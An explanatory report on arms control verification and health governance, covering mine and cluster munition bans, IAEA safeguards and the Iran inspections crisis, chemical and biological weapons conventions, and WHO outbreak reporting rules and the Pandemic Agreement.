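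Parties to the two older treaties have destroyed large stockpiles. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), from the campaigns' own research arm, counts 94 states that have finished destroying their mines. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the equivalent report on cluster munitions, lists 42 parties that have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, including 179 million bomblets. No party has been shown to have used cluster munitions since 2008. Cluster munitions were used in May 2026 in the north of Mali, which is a party, but Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) notes that nobody could establish who used them.

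This shows that members mostly keep their promises. It is weaker evidence that the treaties caused the change, because the states that need a weapon least are the most likely to give it up. The behaviour of states that refused to join is a harder test of the treaties' influence, and the results are mixed.

The best evidence that the treaties had an effect is in weapons production. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. The Monitor now lists 12 that make or acquire them or have not ruled out doing so, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active. The United States is not on that list, although it never joined the mine ban treaty. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them, citing the political difficulty of getting export sales approved. The mine ban treaty cannot have caused the American moratorium on exporting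 antipersonnel mines, which people also cite as evidence, because the moratorium dates from 1992, five years before the treaty.

More recent evidence points the other way. In late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International. That December the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not parties to the treaty. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey through private companies, one of them Bulgarian. Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which forbids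 its members to assist in such transfers.

Eighteen countries outside the treaty still produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Researchers found signs of new production in nine of them, including Poland and Romania, two of the three governments that refused to sign up in Oslo in 2007. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The weapons killed or injured 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine.

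Ukraine belongs to the Mine Ban Convention but not to the cluster munitions treaty, which allows a rough comparison within a single war. It accepted American cluster munitions in the summer of 2023 and has used them. American antipersonnel mines came more than a year later, and researchers found signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025 but could not determine its scale. This is consistent with the Mine Ban Convention having delayed and limited Ukraine's acceptance and use of mines without preventing either. But the United States had its own policy restricting mines, which could explain much of the delay.

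The nuclear weapons ban shows no sign of having affected arsenals. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the world stockpile is expected to grow. Supporters hope instead to weaken the legitimacy of nuclear deterrence among those states' allies. There was a little movement at first, when Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden sent observers to the first meeting of the parties in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*. But Germany said there that joining "would collide with our membership in NATO", and Finland and Sweden have since entered the alliance.

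Many armies owned mines and cluster munitions but could manage without them, so treaties among willing states led to the destruction of millions of these weapons. The treaty banning nuclear weapons did not eliminate any, because the states willing to join it had none.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports that its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024 and that the exit took effect on 6 March 2025, after the required six months' notice. Within two weeks, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Convention, and Finland followed in April. Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025) gives the withdrawal dates as 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026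 for Poland.

Ukraine could not do the same, because under the convention a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. The drafters evidently wanted to stop members from leaving when they were most tempted to. Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not permit.

The treaty lost only five of its 166 parties, and Lebanon joined in the same period. But all five states border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022. The treaty therefore lost members in the part of Europe where their governments think a war is most likely. A common worry among defenders of consensus is that a ban without the main military powers restrains only those powers' neighbours. The departures support this only partly, because the neighbours could leave when they judged the risk too great,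 and they stayed for years before doing so.

Casualty counts are a poor measure of either treaty's success. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The total includes casualties from mines laid decades ago and from armed groups' improvised devices, and a new promise by a government can't prevent either. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

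### Should the autonomous weapons talks leave the CCW?

The General Assembly has already taken up the subject, though it has not yet moved the negotiations:

- In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with four against and 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.
- In December 2024 a second resolution passed by 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, and led to two days of informal consultations in New York the following May.
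- In November 2025 the First Committee backed a third by 156 to five. The United States was now among the opponents.
- In October 2026 the First Committee vote was 163 in favour, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* announced, with five against.

None of these resolutions convened a treaty conference. A resolution to convene one would need far fewer than 163 votes, since the Assembly launched the nuclear ban talks with 113. It would probably lose some of the 163, because agreeing that somebody should negotiate an instrument is much easier for a government than agreeing to negotiate a binding one in a new forum over American and Russian objections.

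The first argument for leaving Geneva is that 13 years of talks there have led only to the mandate that the review conference adopted in November 2026. Deen (2026) reported this outcome under the title *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the same conference to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Talks in New York would also be open to UN members that never joined the CCW. The CCW's mandate centres on the law of armed conflict, so the use of such weapons by police or border guards, which many campaigners also want to regulate, would be easier to raise elsewhere.

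Opponents can answer that the major military powers would not join the new treaty, which is also the usual argument for keeping consensus. Governments near Russia have already withdrawn from the mine ban, a long-standing prohibition on a simple weapon, and it is hard to imagine them accepting a new ban on drones of the kind that Ukraine relies on.

The earlier bans on mines and cluster munitions depend heavily on outsiders who can recognise the weapon, which would be harder with autonomous weapons. A mine or an unexploded bomblet is physical evidence, and NGO researchers have built annual reports on it. But the same drone may fly under human control one day and pick its own targets the next, and the wreckage may not show which it was doing. Public shame works less well when nobody can tell whether a state has broken the rule. This problem would also affect a protocol within the CCW, but it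 matters more for a treaty outside it, which would have to influence the great powers mainly through their reputation.

Whether leaving the forum is worthwhile depends largely on the treaty's purpose. Leaving is a poor way to restrain Russia and the United States in the next few years. It looks better as a way to set rules among the many armies that have not yet bought these weapons, and to give their suppliers a reason to design for human control. The mine ban did something similar for states that were willing to join, and it had some effect on producers that were not.

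States can work in Geneva until 2028 while preparing a conference elsewhere, and a credible plan to leave could help them in the CCW. When Norway started its own talks on cluster munitions, the United States agreed within months to negotiate in Geneva. But it then supported a far weaker agreement than the treaty adopted in Dublin, so supporters of a ban would need to decide in advance the weakest text they would accept. They would also need a government willing to host and pay for the alternative talks, as Canada and Norway did.

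## Verification, and the biological weapons treaty that lacks it

Verification means collecting and checking evidence that states are keeping their obligations. NGOs do much of this work for mines and cluster munitions. But a government can develop nuclear or chemical weapons secretly in factories for years, so the treaties on those weapons provide for international inspections of the plants. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) does not provide for inspections, and its parties have disagreed since the 1990s about whether inspectors would detect violations.

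### The aim of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. Its approximately 180 member states meet every September in a General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes the most important decisions about verification. The Board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, usually by simple majority, and no member has a veto. Director General Rafael Grossi heads the secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

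Under the NPT, every party without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material. Their aim under the standard agreement is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, explains how a panel of advisers put numbers on these terms in 1977. A significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if either is still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The deadline is longer for material that needs more work before it can be used in a bomb.

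Cochran, a physicist then at an American environmental group, thought these goals too lax. The IAEA itself estimated that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb parts in seven to ten days, well within the month the goals allowed. A month would also give diplomats too little time to stop the state. He also wanted the quantities cut to about an eighth. The agency treats all these numbers as guidelines for planning inspections, so missing one has no legal consequence.

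### Declarations and accounts

A state first declares its nuclear material and every facility that holds it, including the design of each building. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. Inspectors compare a facility's design with the actual building, partly to find any route material could leave by without being measured.

The IAEA's original rule let a state wait to declare a new nuclear plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Under the current version, modified Code 3.1, the state must declare the plant as soon as it decides to build it. Iran stopped applying this version in February 2021. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, no other state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement has refused to apply it.

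After the declaration comes bookkeeping. The operator records everything that enters and leaves, and about once a year measures what is actually there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Inspectors can easily account for the nuclear material at an ordinary power station, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that they can count. This is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Every measurement there has some error, and some of the plutonium sticks to the pipes or goes out with the waste. The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is therefore almost never zero, even if everyone is honest.

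Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, or 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors set the alarm threshold at 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 132 kg. But a theft of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to understate the loss as to overstate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 times the uncertainty, which brings it to 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg. That is 33 significant quantities.

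These figures are close to those for a real plant, Rokkasho in Japan. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kg for the plant, using the same 1% error and slightly less plutonium.

### How inspectors narrow the gap

The simplest remedy is to balance the material accounts more often. If the same plant does this every week, only about 160 kg passes through between balances. The uncertainty falls to 1.6 kg and the smallest detectable loss to about 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore estimate what is in the tanks while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Those estimates add errors that this calculation leaves out.

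Weekly balances are also better at catching a sudden theft than a slow one. Someone who removed 2 kg a week would stay below every weekly alarm and have about 100 kg after a year. Inspectors look for this pattern by testing many weeks of results together. Random errors tend to cancel out over that period, but a scale that always reads slightly wrong produces the same steady drift as a slow theft.

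Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American NGO critical of plutonium fuel, collected cases in which plutonium accounts did not balance. At a Japanese fuel plant, 69 kg of plutonium built up inside the equipment by 1994. Accounting for it took more than two years after the problem became public, and replacing the equipment cost $100 million. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of the leak appeared in the accounts, but only eight months after it began, although the operator had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. Nobody has shown that anyone stole material in either case. The examples are old and come from a committed critic, but they support his point that with accounts alone, a loss of several bombs' worth of plutonium can go unexplained for a long time.

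The agency's inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, these measures reduce the need for repeated measurement and help confirm that material follows its expected route. As long as the seal is intact and the camera has kept recording, the last measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, and a break in it can be permanent. In June 2022 Iran removed cameras that had recorded, among other things, its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

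Inspectors also visit in person to count and weigh items, check the seals and take samples, which laboratories can analyse to within 0.1 to 1%. Since the mid-1990s they have also wiped surfaces in enrichment plants for dust, because a few particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared. Miller, whom Cochran quotes, considered this a significant deterrent. He also pointed out that the procedures of the time could not detect whether a plant was making more low-enriched uranium than its operator declared, and that this surplus would give a secret enrichment plant elsewhere a head start.

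### Undeclared sites and the Additional Protocol

The safeguards described so far mainly check what a state has declared. The weakness of this approach became clear in 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been visiting. In response, the Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, and let inspectors into more locations on as little as 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force.

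When a state applies the Additional Protocol, the IAEA may be able to conclude that the state has no undeclared nuclear material, rather than only that its declared material has stayed in peaceful use. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and ended its voluntary application in February 2021.

Even so, small sites are hard to find. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year could fit into about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts. Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that every hidden activity would be found.

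When inspectors cannot settle a problem, the Director General reports it to the Board, which can find the state in non-compliance. The IAEA's statute then requires the Board to report the finding to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw technical help and suspend the state's membership privileges.

### What the agency no longer knows about Iran

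On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

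By the agency's last accounts, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 60% stock. It contains around 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits Grossi's warning, reported in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months.

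Several attempts to resume inspections failed. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, agreed new procedures with Grossi in Cairo in September, and declared them void on 20 November, the day the Board demanded details of the stockpile. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. It asked for access but did not get it. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

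The IAEA said in its June report that it "cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. By November the agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) cites diplomats who believe the plant is in the tunnels, but a senior diplomat described its location and status as unknown.

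On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Under a consensus rule, the three opponents could have blocked it. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolution called this step mandatory and said the Board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran time.

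Iran's foreign ministry replied that the supposed non-compliance was a result of the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the Board's original finding, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned much older conduct. They are a better defence of Iran's behaviour since then. Inspectors could not have worked during the bombing, and Iran told the agency in November that it would not discuss their return while the American president was threatening further strikes. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. If the uranium has survived at a site known only to Iran, an honest declaration would reveal a target to its enemies. Western governments answer that the agency sees no technical or safety obstacle to inspections now, and Grossi maintains that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances. That position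 is legally strong, but it gives a government expecting an attack little reason to comply.

The referral is unlikely to change much. In September 2025, the Security Council had already reinstated six older resolutions that require Iran to stop enriching uranium. Russia can veto any new resolution, and *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) aligned Iran with a joint statement that Russia delivered to the Board. The four Western governments were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

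If inspectors return, they can measure whatever uranium Iran shows them. They may still be unable to account for the whole stockpile, because some of it could be under rubble or lost, and it would be difficult to tell that part from anything Iran had hidden. Safeguards provided a precise figure for the stockpile up to the day before the war and an official warning that the figure was no longer valid, but they could not keep inspectors in the country without Iran's consent.

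### Chemical weapons inspections

The OPCW opened in The Hague in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force, and has 193 member states. Its annual conference and executive council try for consensus but can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

For its first 26 years, the OPCW's largest task was to watch members destroy the weapons they had declared, which contained more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The OPCW also has the permanent task of monitoring the chemical industry. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, to chemicals such as phosgene, which plastics makers use in bulk. Companies that handle more than a set amount must report it through their governments, and the OPCW inspects around 240 industrial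 sites in a normal year. Inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and is not making anything on the most dangerous list. They do not try to account for every kilogram, because the industry is too large for that.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop the inspection. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and it may cover up equipment and documents unrelated to the accusation. No state has ever used this power, although on paper it is one of the strongest in any arms treaty.

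If a challenge inspection finds nothing, the state that requested it looks foolish, may have revealed an intelligence source, and can expect a demand for an inspection in return. In Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and then gave incomplete declarations for years, the OPCW instead sent fact-finding missions and repeatedly asked about the gaps. In 2018 members voted by 82 to 24 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the organisation estimated that more than 100 sites might have had some link to the old programme, far more than Syria had declared. The threat of a challenge inspection, which defenders say is enough to deter cheating, may deter some states but evidently did not deter Syria.

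### What the biological convention has instead

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Compulsory, for all nuclear material | Compulsory, for listed chemicals and certain plants | Annual returns that nobody checks |
| Routine inspections | Yes | Yes | None |
| Inspections on suspicion | Special inspections at the agency's request | Challenge inspections at any member's request | None under the treaty |
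| Who can find a breach | Board of Governors, by vote | Executive council and conference, by vote | No treaty body; complaints go to the Security Council |

The BWC came into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). They meet every year, but the treaty has no governing council to act between meetings. The 2006 review conference set up a small support unit inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, and the 2022 conference agreed to add a fourth staff member. The unit prepares meetings, collects reports and advises governments that ask for it. It has no inspectors or laboratory and no authority to question what a government tells it.

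Since 1987 the parties have promised to exchange information every year, in what they call confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. In most years since then, fewer than half of the parties have sent one in. Other governments may still find a completed form useful to compare with their own intelligence, but a state with a secret programme is unlikely to list it.

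A party that suspects another of a violation can call a meeting or complain to the Security Council. In 2022 Russia did both, accusing the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The meeting reached no agreed conclusion. In the Security Council, only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The accused governments could point to a lack of evidence, but no international inspector had visited the laboratories, so Russia could keep repeating the claim.

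The UN Secretary-General also has a mechanism for investigating the alleged use of biological or chemical weapons. The General Assembly asked for it in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it a year later. Any UN member can request an investigation, and the Secretary-General assembles a team from experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. In 2013 such a team, with help from the OPCW and WHO, confirmed that sarin had been used on a large scale near Damascus. No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism to investigate an alleged biological attack. It has no permanent inspectorate, and a team needs the consent of the state it wants to visit. The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons, so it cannot investigate a laboratory for developing one that nobody has released.

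### The protocol that failed in 2001

These arrangements looked inadequate long before 2022. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had continued a large biological weapons programme after joining the convention it had helped to write. In 1994 the parties set up a group to negotiate a protocol that would include measures to check compliance.

By spring 2001 the Hungarian chair of the negotiations, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have made short visits to a random selection of these sites, asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong, and investigated suspected breaches at a member's request.

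The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, that it would expose defence work and trade secrets at honest laboratories, and that redrafting could not fix these problems. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations stopped. Other governments also had objections, and some were probably content to let Washington take the blame, but most had been prepared to keep negotiating. The parties have not attempted a full protocol since.

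### Is it possible to verify a ban on biological weapons?

The case against verification starts from the fact that microbes multiply. Uranium does not, so nuclear inspectors can compare a stock with a significant quantity. Some bacteria double every half hour, so a culture with enough food can grow about a millionfold in ten hours. A state can destroy its whole stock before an inspection and regrow it from one vial, so an inspector would learn nothing by subtracting closing stock from opening stock.

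Intent is also hard to judge, because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and research on how a disease spreads may serve either purpose. A small weapons laboratory would be hard to find, since it needs no unusual building or power supply and there are many thousands of legitimate laboratories. Sceptics conclude that a weak inspectorate would be worse than none, because it would miss the serious cheats, burden everyone else and issue falsely reassuring reports.

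Iraq is the most useful counterexample. UN inspectors there in the 1990s never found a filled biological weapon, but they could count imports of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more than its hospitals could need, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Confronted with this evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons, and it admitted much more after a senior official defected the following month. The inspectors needed four years to get this far, even with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country. No state would accept such powers voluntarily, so Iraq shows that detection is possible under good conditions but is weaker evidence of what inspectors could achieve under an ordinary treaty.

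How easily inspectors could detect a weapons programme also depends on the type of weapon. An army that wants to spray anthrax over a city needs tonnes of growth medium, drying equipment, test ranges and trained people, which gives inspectors many chances to notice something. But a tiny amount of a contagious virus could cause a pandemic, because infected people would spread it. The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest for the weapons that could kill the most people. Better sequencing and analysis of trade data or satellite images may help detect large programmes, but they seem unlikely to reliably reveal one small team working in an otherwise legitimate laboratory.

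Sceptics are wrong to treat near-certain detection as the minimum standard for verification. Nuclear accounting alone cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium from a large reprocessing plant, yet few people oppose inspecting such plants. Inspectors combine accounting with seals, cameras, sampling and visits, and a government that diverts material has to evade all of them. Random visits to biological laboratories could similarly make a secret programme more expensive and increase the number of people who have to lie. Even if the chance of detection were modest, it could deter a government that expected severe consequences.

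The worry about false reassurance is better founded, since the IAEA's inspections before 1991 made Iraq look more innocent than it was. The agency now separates what it has checked from what it cannot rule out. A biological inspectorate could address the worry by doing the same, although governments and newspapers might still take "found no violation" to mean that there was none.

Inspections could also help an innocent state, which the sceptics mostly ignore. In 2022 Ukraine and the United States had no standing body that could examine the laboratories and publish its findings. Russia might have rejected such findings, but undecided governments would have had better evidence than competing statements.

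On balance, the arguments against verification rule out a system modelled on nuclear safeguards, but not a more modest one of compulsory declarations, random visits and investigations on request, so long as nobody presents it as proof that a state has no weapons. Even the United States has shifted its position slightly. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI verification system for it. Such a system could help analysts sort through data, but governments would still have to supply the data honestly or let someone collect it.

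### The working group before the 2027 review conference

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention, open to all parties and deciding by consensus. It is due to make recommendations to the next review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists its seven areas:

- international cooperation and assistance
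- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness in case of an attack
- organisation, institutions and finance

The parties had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but after the group's ninth session in August 2026 they had no final report and only five negotiating days left. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, urged delegations to look for practical compromises, and much of the work moved into smaller consultations.

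Most of the progress in August was on a proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The parties came closer to agreeing on its reporting schedule, which would include annual reports to the parties and a compilation for each review conference. They have long argued over whether a small committee of experts or a group open to every state should do the reviewing. The mechanism would have no power to inspect anyone, but it could give the parties a shared view of which new methods make weapons easier to build or detect. They would need that shared view before they could design a serious verification system. Many developing countries want a parallel mechanism for cooperation and assistance, so the science mechanism may not be able to go ahead alone.

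The hardest dispute in August was over transfer controls. The convention forbids its parties from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, but also promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. States that mainly import such goods stress the promise and regard export restrictions as unfair. Exporters insist on their right to refuse a sale that could contribute to a weapon. The treaty supports both positions, and either side could hold up the whole report by refusing to compromise.

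The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent scientific body, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Of these three, the negotiations have come closest to creating the scientific body. On verification, the 2027 conference seems likely to agree to further study at most. A new protocol would require a full negotiation, which the parties have not yet agreed to begin.

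## Reporting outbreaks and sharing pathogens through the World Health Organization

An outbreak can start in a weapons laboratory, a hospital or an animal market, and at first nobody may know which. Whatever the source, governments must report it to WHO by a deadline they have accepted as members. WHO cannot send inspectors into a country that refuses them, but its members let its Director-General declare an emergency over a government's objection.

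### How WHO makes rules

All member states sit in the World Health Assembly, which meets in Geneva every May. It sets WHO's policy and budget and elects the Director-General, who heads the secretariat. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus has held the post since 2017. The Assembly also elects 34 states to three-year terms, and each appoints a health specialist to the Executive Board. The Board prepares the Assembly's agenda and helps carry out its decisions. The Assembly usually decides by consensus but can vote. NGOs in official relations with WHO may attend but not vote.

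WHO's constitution lets the Assembly make binding rules in two ways. Under Article 19, it can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Under Article 21, it can adopt regulations on a few technical subjects, including measures to stop diseases crossing borders, and these bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. Governments often do nothing, which leaves them outside a treaty but bound by a regulation.

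The International Health Regulations of 2005 are the main example. The World Health Assembly amended them on 1 June 2024, and the Director-General formally notified governments on 19 September. Governments then had ten months to reject the amendments, which took effect a year after the notice. The United States, which has since left WHO, rejected them in July 2025, so the old text still applied to it. A state can also accept an amendment with a reservation. If a third of the other states object to the reservation and the state does not withdraw it, the Assembly can reject it by majority vote.

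### When a state must report an outbreak

The previous regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The SARS epidemic of 2003, which China was slow to disclose, showed the danger of a fixed list. The current rules, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out in full, cover any event that might spread disease internationally, whatever its origin. They work as follows:

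1. National authorities assess every urgent report from local health services within 48 hours.
2. If the disease is smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype, the state must notify WHO. One case is enough.
3. For anything else of potential international concern, the authorities ask four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?
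4. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise it reassesses as it learns more, and should keep WHO informed in the meantime.

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan issued the first public report of what became COVID-19, announcing 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. Nobody had identified one of the four diseases listed in the International Health Regulations, so the regulations' four questions applied. The potential impact was serious, since several patients were very ill and the infection might spread. The event was also unusual, because the regulations give an unknown cause as an example of an unusual event. Those two answers were enough to require China to notify the WHO. There was also a risk of travel restrictions, since SARS had led to them. Only the risk of international spread was debatable,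 because officials had not yet confirmed that people were infecting each other.

The test gave the correct result, but the reporting was slow. WHO staff found the announcement online and asked China about it on 1 January. China sent information on 3 January, although the regulations require at least a first reply within 24 hours.

Other cases require more judgement. A large cholera outbreak is serious but expected in a country that has one every rainy season. Whether the government must report it may depend on how close the outbreak is to a border.

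The 24 hours also run from the assessment, not from the first case. A government that uses all its time can take 72 hours after the news reaches the capital, and a hospital may already have taken weeks to recognise the problem. Politicians can add to the delay. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* says that the office responsible for notifying WHO first seeks approval from the health ministry, even for diseases on the list of four, though the office must still meet the 24-hour limit.

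WHO can act on news reports and other unofficial sources, but it must first ask the government concerned to confirm them. If that government refuses help and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. Before the 2024 amendments, the text said only that WHO "may" do so. There is no penalty for hiding an outbreak, and the amendments describe the new committee on implementation as "non-punitive".

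Reporting an outbreak honestly can hurt a country's economy, however. South Africa told WHO about the omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. States are supposed to avoid unnecessary interference with traffic under the regulations, which cannot stop a government from closing its airports. The risk of such restrictions gives governments an economic reason to delay their assessment of the next outbreak.

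### Who declares an emergency

Since the 2005 regulations came into force in June 2007, the Director-General has been able to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and a committee of experts, but makes the final decision alone. If the state disagrees, the matter goes to the committee after 48 hours. The state can argue its case there but cannot postpone the meeting.

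The committee cannot block a declaration either. In July 2022 nine members advised against declaring an emergency over mpox and six were in favour, but Tedros declared one. Leaving the decision to the director-general avoids the deadlock seen in the arms control forums, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on one person's judgement. In January 2020 the committee was split over the new coronavirus, and Tedros waited a week before declaring an emergency on 30 January.

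A declaration lets the Director-General issue recommendations on matters such as travel and screening. These lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. They are not binding, which is partly why states agreed to this much central authority.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It requires a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- wide spread within and between several states
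- more patients than their health systems can handle
- substantial social or economic disruption
- a need for rapid international action involving the whole of government and society

A high risk of the first three is enough, so the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. The new level adds little to WHO's powers under the regulations. It would matter legally mainly because of a separate treaty, under which it triggers a claim on vaccines.

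### The Pandemic Agreement

The Assembly adopted that treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation. In committee the day before, 124 states voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland and Russia. The United States had already left the talks. Because the Assembly used Article 19, states will not become bound this time by failing to object.

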